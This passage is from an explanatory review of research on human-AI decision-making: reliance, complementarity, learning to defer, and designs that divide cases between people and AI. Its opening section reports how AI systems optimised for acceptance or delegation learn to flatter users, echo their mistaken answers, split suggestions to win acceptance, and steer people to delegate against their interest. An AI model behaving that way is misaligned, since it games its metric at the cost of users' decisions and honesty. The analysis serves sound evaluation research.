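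Acceptance is a poor measure of accuracy, because people readily accept answers they already agree with. In the earlier example based on Berger and colleagues' datasets, the loan officer was right 70% of the time by herself and 75% of the time after reviewing an AI's suggestions. At those rates, she accepts about 72% of the suggestions. If the bank replaced this AI with one that predicted her own answer, she would accept every suggestion but be right only 70% of the time. Training that rewarded only acceptance would favour the AI that predicts her answer.

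*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) likewise warns that designing an AI to agree with people to gain their trust may reinforce their mistaken intuitions. Arghal and colleagues cite evidence that training language models on human feedback, a standard practice, can make the models flatter and deceive.

An AI can also get more of its suggestions accepted by offering less at a time. Suppose each line of a seven-line code suggestion has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others. The whole suggestion has only a 48% chance of being right, so an AI designed to get its suggestions accepted should offer one line at a time. But the programmer would then have to stop and check seven suggestions instead of one.

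Mozannar and colleagues found signs of this problem when they used a model of acceptance to choose how much of the known solution to suggest for each of 164 programming problems. Every option was correct, so the complete solution was normally the most useful. But when the programmer had already written at least one line, the model's top choice was at most the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems, and a single word or symbol for at least 40. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may often have been short, so its preference for short suggestions may come partly from the data rather than from using acceptance as the goal.

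For outright delegation, the equivalent risk is an AI designed to get people to delegate as many cases as possible. Greenwood and colleagues show that such an AI can be far worse for users than one that leaves some cases to them. Suppose that domestic and foreign trips are equally common, and that the right amount to spend is $20 or $30 on a domestic trip and $0 or $50 on a foreign one. Only the AI can see which amount in each pair applies, and only the traveller can see whether the trip is domestic or foreign.

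If the traveller decided for herself, she would always spend $25, with an average squared error of 25 on domestic trips and 625 on foreign ones. The best AI for her spends $0 or $50. She delegates only her foreign trips to it, which are half of all her trips, and her average squared error over all trips is 12.5. A company that wanted her to delegate every trip could offer an AI that spends $16 or $34, with a squared error of 16 on domestic trips and 256 on foreign ones. Both errors are lower than her own, so she would delegate every trip, but her average squared error would be 136, about 11 times as high as with the best AI.

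The company could truthfully report that its customers delegate every trip and are better off than if they decided for themselves. But its usage data would not show that a much better AI was possible.

Developers can reduce these risks by rewarding an AI for good outcomes, as Modiste does when it learns from whether the person's final decision was right. If outcomes arrive too late, developers can look at what people do after accepting a suggestion. Jiang and colleagues measured how much programmers changed suggested code after accepting it. Heavy editing suggests that the code needed work, but a programmer who has not noticed a bug will leave it unchanged.

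## How modelling the choice differs from research on human-AI complementarity

A choice model predicts whether a loan officer will rely on an AI. Research on complementarity tests whether she and the AI together make better decisions than either would alone. The two kinds of research often use the same experiments, but how accurately a model predicts her reliance doesn't show how well she and the AI decide together.

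### Predicting choices and improving decisions

Researchers can often fit a choice model to a record of people's choices without knowing which decisions were right. They judge it by how well it predicts new choices, and designers use it to anticipate how people will respond to changes to the AI.

A study of complementarity needs the right answers and the results of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. It measures success by joint accuracy, or by joint payoff if some errors are worse than others. An organisation can use the findings to decide whether to give the work to the person, the AI or both.

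Suppose an AI gives the right yes-or-no answer on 80 of 100 loan applications, including 15 of the 20 from restaurants. A loan officer distrusts it on restaurants, so she reverses its answers there and accepts the rest. A choice model with one input, whether the applicant is a restaurant, predicts all 100 of her choices to accept or reverse. But she makes only 70 right decisions, 65 on other businesses and five on restaurants, so the pair does worse than the AI would have done alone.

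Now suppose she rejects exactly the 20 wrong suggestions because of what applicants tell her in interviews. She and the AI together are then right every time. But a choice model given only the written applications may be unable to do better than predict an 80% chance that she accepts each suggestion.

### What counts as complementarity

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, distinguish complementarity, which they call synergy, from augmentation, where the pair need only outperform the person. Augmentation is a weak test when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person could pass it by accepting all of the AI's recommendations. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that there would then be little reason to involve the person, apart from ethical and legal ones.

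*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) instead defines complementarity as the pair doing better than the AI only. If an officer is right 85% of the time, her AI 80% and the pair 83%, the pair meets this definition, although the officer would have done better without the AI.

### Combining independent judgements

One way to achieve complementarity is to take the choice away from the person. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, collected about 29,000 classifications of distorted photographs from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers gave a probability for each of the 16 categories for the same photographs. A statistical model then combined one person's answer with one classifier's to make the final decision. The person never saw the classifier's output,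 so nobody chose whether to rely on it.

Merging works best when the two parties make different mistakes. In the model, each party gives every category a score, and *s* measures how clearly those scores separate the right category from the wrong ones. If two equally good parties have scores with correlation *ρ*, the pair's separation is

*s* × √(2/(1 + *ρ*)).

The correlation was about 0.7 between two people and about 0.4 between a person and a classifier. At those values, adding a second person improves the separation by 8%, and adding an equally good classifier improves it by 20%. A classifier with 80% of the person's separation would still help slightly more than a second person. The advantage disappears if the classifier is much weaker. A person paired with AlexNet, the least accurate of the five classifiers, did not always do better than two people.

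Steyvers and colleagues therefore use a demanding test of complementarity, in which a person and a classifier must beat both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. They also found that confidence helps determine how much weight the formula should give each answer. On the most distorted photographs, the combination was right 63.6% of the time when it used only the two answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used both parties' confidence and a record of their typical mistakes.

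*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method to language models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed medical professionals and AIs were more accurate than either alone, again because the professionals and the AIs made different errors. The tiebreaker method described earlier also collects separate judgements, but a second person, not a formula, settles disagreements.

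A formula for combining two opinions can account for evidence they share, but a person who combines them herself may count that evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) includes this mistake, called correlation neglect, in a model of complementarity. Suppose the officer and the AI both put the chance of default at 70% because of the same credit score. The AI's estimate gives her no new information, so she should stay at 70%. If she treats it as independent and multiplies the odds, she arrives at 84%.

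### Letting the AI assign the cases

In learning to defer, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. It is trained on the right answers and a set of human answers, so it learns where people tend to go wrong. For each new case, it estimates its own chance of being right and the person's, and assigns the decision to whichever has the higher estimate. If it estimates 75% for itself and 85% for the officer on a restaurant loan, the officer decides. The system makes the delegation choice, whereas an AI designed around human categories leaves that choice to the user.

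The method usually treats the person as a fixed source of errors. Developers train and test it on simulated answers or on answers that people gave without AI involvement, and assume that people will perform the same way once an AI assigns their work. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this assumption with 196 people and the photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. One group classified images that they knew an AI had passed to them, another classified images from the same selection without knowing this, and a third classified randomly chosen images.

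People were more accurate on the images the AI had selected for them, and the combined result beat both people and the AI working alone. Knowing about the selection made no difference, which supports the assumption for this task. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to people's greater belief in their own ability. But the AI had selected images it predicted people would get right, so they may have felt more able because the images suited them. A doctor who spends months reading only the scans an AI is likely to get wrong might respond differently.

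### A manager that allocates control

A third party can also make the delegation choice. In *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) trained a manager program to choose, at every step of a task, whether a human or an AI should act next. Both the human and the AI were simulated. The simulated human chose actions by recalling similar past situations, weighted by how recent and frequent they were, and the AI used a standard trial-and-error learning method.

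The two moved through a grid of 10 rows and 15 columns towards a goal. In some cells, one or both were prone to make a wrong move. The manager could see the team's position and, at the end of each game, whether the team had reached the goal and in how many steps. The manager could not see the individual moves, so it had to learn from the final results which of them to put in charge of each cell.

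The manager learned to avoid the party that was prone to error in a given cell. In cells where one party erred 25% of the time and the other 75%, it almost always chose the first. The managed team performed up to about 80% better than a party working alone, and up to 38% better than a team whose manager chose at random. These are best cases, and the manager needed 20,000 practice games, more than a real person would play. A person's habits would also change over that many games.

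This method is closer to choice modelling than the others because the manager has to predict how each party will perform in a particular situation. But Fuchs and colleagues do not predict when a person would hand over control herself, because she never makes that choice.

### What experiments have found on average

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. They screened 5,126 papers and found 74 from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments, which yielded 370 comparisons.

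The table gives average differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which measures them in standard deviations. A positive figure means the person and the AI did better together.

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| With the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| With the better of the two, where the person was better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
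| With the better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| With the better of the two, choosing from fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| With the better of the two, creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Results varied so much between experiments that this average is a poor predictor of how any particular system will perform. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no reliable difference.

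Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and equally accurate AIs for different tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. But people who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question can add little information, however well they judge the AI.

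AI models have also become more accurate on many tasks since the experiments were run. If the pattern still holds, involving people now lowers accuracy on more of those tasks.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026) reanalyses the same 74 papers and suggests that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. The average difference between the human–AI combination and the better of the two alone was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it (positive values favour the combination). The evidence that these two figures differ is weak.

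The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). People may need to find out when an AI is wrong before its explanations help them. However, only 24 comparisons combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks.

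### Relying the wrong amount or on the wrong cases

When a person and an AI together perform worse than they could, their joint accuracy alone does not show what the person did wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* splits the loss into two parts, using only the cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's. One part comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other from following it in the wrong cases.

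Suppose the officer and her AI agree on 60 of 100 applications and are right on 54 of those. They disagree on 20 routine applications, where the AI is right on 16, and on 20 unusual ones, where it is right on 6. Alone, the AI would get 76 right and the officer 72. An ideal decision-maker who had to choose between their answers would follow the AI on the routine disagreements and the officer on the unusual ones, and get 84 right. The pair can therefore get at most 8 more right than its better member, the AI.

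In fact, she follows the AI on five routine disagreements and five unusual ones, which gives 73 right decisions on average. An ideal decision-maker limited to following the AI ten times would do so on routine applications and get 78 right. She loses 11 right decisions in total, six because she relies on the AI too little and five because she relies on it for the wrong applications. The framework divides each loss by the possible gain of eight, which gives a reliance loss of 0.75 and a discrimination loss of about 0.63. Their sum exceeds 1 because she does worse than the AI alone.

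The two losses resemble response bias and discrimination in signal detection, but this method measures them by how much they reduce accuracy. Following the AI too rarely reduces accuracy very little if the person and the AI are about equally likely to be right in every disagreement. The calculation also avoids a contradiction that arises in some studies. In these, the pair does worse than the AI, which suggests that people should have followed it more, yet most of the errors come from accepting its wrong suggestions.

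A choice model can help test why the officer follows the AI too rarely, as long as researchers also measure her beliefs.

### When more reliance does not mean better decisions

The number of suggestions a person accepts does not determine how accurate she will be. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right on seven of ten yes-or-no decisions and a person who accepts seven of its suggestions. If she accepts exactly the right ones, all ten decisions are right. If all three of her rejections are of right suggestions, only four are. If she accepts a share *A* of the suggestions without being able to tell right from wrong, her expected accuracy is

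*pA* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *A*),

where *p* is the AI's accuracy. That is 58% in this example. As long as the AI is right more than half the time, she would do better by accepting everything.

The same improvement in accuracy can also come from opposite changes in behaviour. Suppose people using this AI accept half of its suggestions at random and make the right decision 50% of the time. With one kind of explanation, they accept only 30% of the suggestions, all of them correct. With another, they accept 90%, and the 10% they reject are all correct. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. If a study measured only accuracy, the explanations would look equally good, although the second made people worse at choosing which suggestions to reject.

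A person who rejects too many of the AI's suggestions cannot beat it. If the AI is right 90% of the time, she has to accept more than 80% of its suggestions to have any chance. But she can also beat it by luck. If the AI is right on seven of ten suggestions and she accepts seven of the ten at random, she has an 18% chance of scoring higher than the AI. Small experiments can therefore appear to show complementarity where there is none.

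Schoeffer and colleagues applied their method to an experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the AI was correct about 67% of the time. Participants accepted 86% to 88% of its suggestions and were correct about 61% of the time, slightly less than if they had accepted the same number of suggestions at random. Accepting more suggestions would have improved their accuracy without improving their judgement.

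### Designing without a detailed model of the user

A designer may not need to know why people accept or reject suggestions. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) base their designs on a single curve, *V*(*x*), the probability that a person decides correctly when the AI reports a calibrated probability *x* that the answer is yes. They call this curve a sufficient statistic because, under their assumptions, it contains everything about the person that the designer needs.

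The key assumption is that a person's accuracy depends only on *x*. It must not depend on how the AI words its report, or on whether 70% describes one kind of case or an average of 50% and 90% cases. The designer can then compare the person's accuracy at each *x* with that of the AI alone, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*. The AI should decide wherever it would be more accurate alone, and the person should decide elsewhere.

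In July 2024, 1,501 Americans checked statements based on Wikipedia with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o. They could search the web and earned money for accuracy. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 57%, the AI alone would have been right 57% of the time, while people were right an estimated 64% of the time. When it put the chance at 81%, people were right only 79% of the time, so they would have done better to follow the AI. The best design had the AI decide alone when it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people.

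Agarwal and colleagues then tested five designs on new participants that September. The table compares the accuracy they predicted from the first experiment with the accuracy they observed.

| Design | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
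| AI decides confident cases; people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% |

The predictions ranked the useful differences between designs correctly. They were also better than predictions that treat people as a fixed source of errors. For statements that the AI placed in the lowest of the three levels, the curve predicted the observed accuracy of 73%, while data from people working without AI predicted 61%.

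A detailed model was therefore unnecessary for the narrow task of dividing cases between people and this AI. The best design also did not depend on people using the AI's advice well. Showing them the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from removing the choice in cases where people would have chosen badly.

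The curve is less useful to someone who wants to change how people decide. It shows that people give the AI too little weight, but they could be underrating the AI or overrating themselves. To separate the two, Agarwal and colleagues had to fit a model of how people combine their own evidence with the AI's. Correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, and correcting people's neglect of the AI by only 0.1. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so training that helps one group might not help another. A bank that must leave every loan decision to an officer would have more use for this kind of model than a bank that can automate decisions.

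### When the AI or the interface changes

Agarwal and colleagues also used their 2024 curve to estimate the best design for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, without testing it on people. With web search, Sol was right on 86.4% of the statements, versus 73.3% for GPT-4o. The share of statements that should go to people fell from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the benefit of involving them fell from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the data, so Sol's accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

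The estimate assumes that a person shown 60% by Sol would be as accurate as one shown 60% by GPT-4o. That is doubtful, because the statements for which Sol's answer is still uncertain after a web search are probably harder for people too. If so, the curve overstates what people can add. A mild version of this problem appeared in the second experiment, where people working without AI did better than the curve predicted, probably because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also easy for them.

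A new interface could also change the curve. Participants learned that the AI's stated probabilities were calibrated, then saw only a number for each statement and found out the right answer afterwards. A chatbot that gives arguments for its answer might lead to different decisions at the same stated probability. Wolczynski and colleagues found that withholding some advice on financial decisions can also change how people treat the rest.

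Detailed choice models have the same weakness. For example, Wang and colleagues' fitted parameters changed with the penalty for errors. Such a model may still help designers find out what has changed, because it separates how people read the AI's confidence from how well they decide alone, which the curve combines. After a change, the safest course with either method is to check its predictions against a small sample of new decisions before relying on the old estimates.
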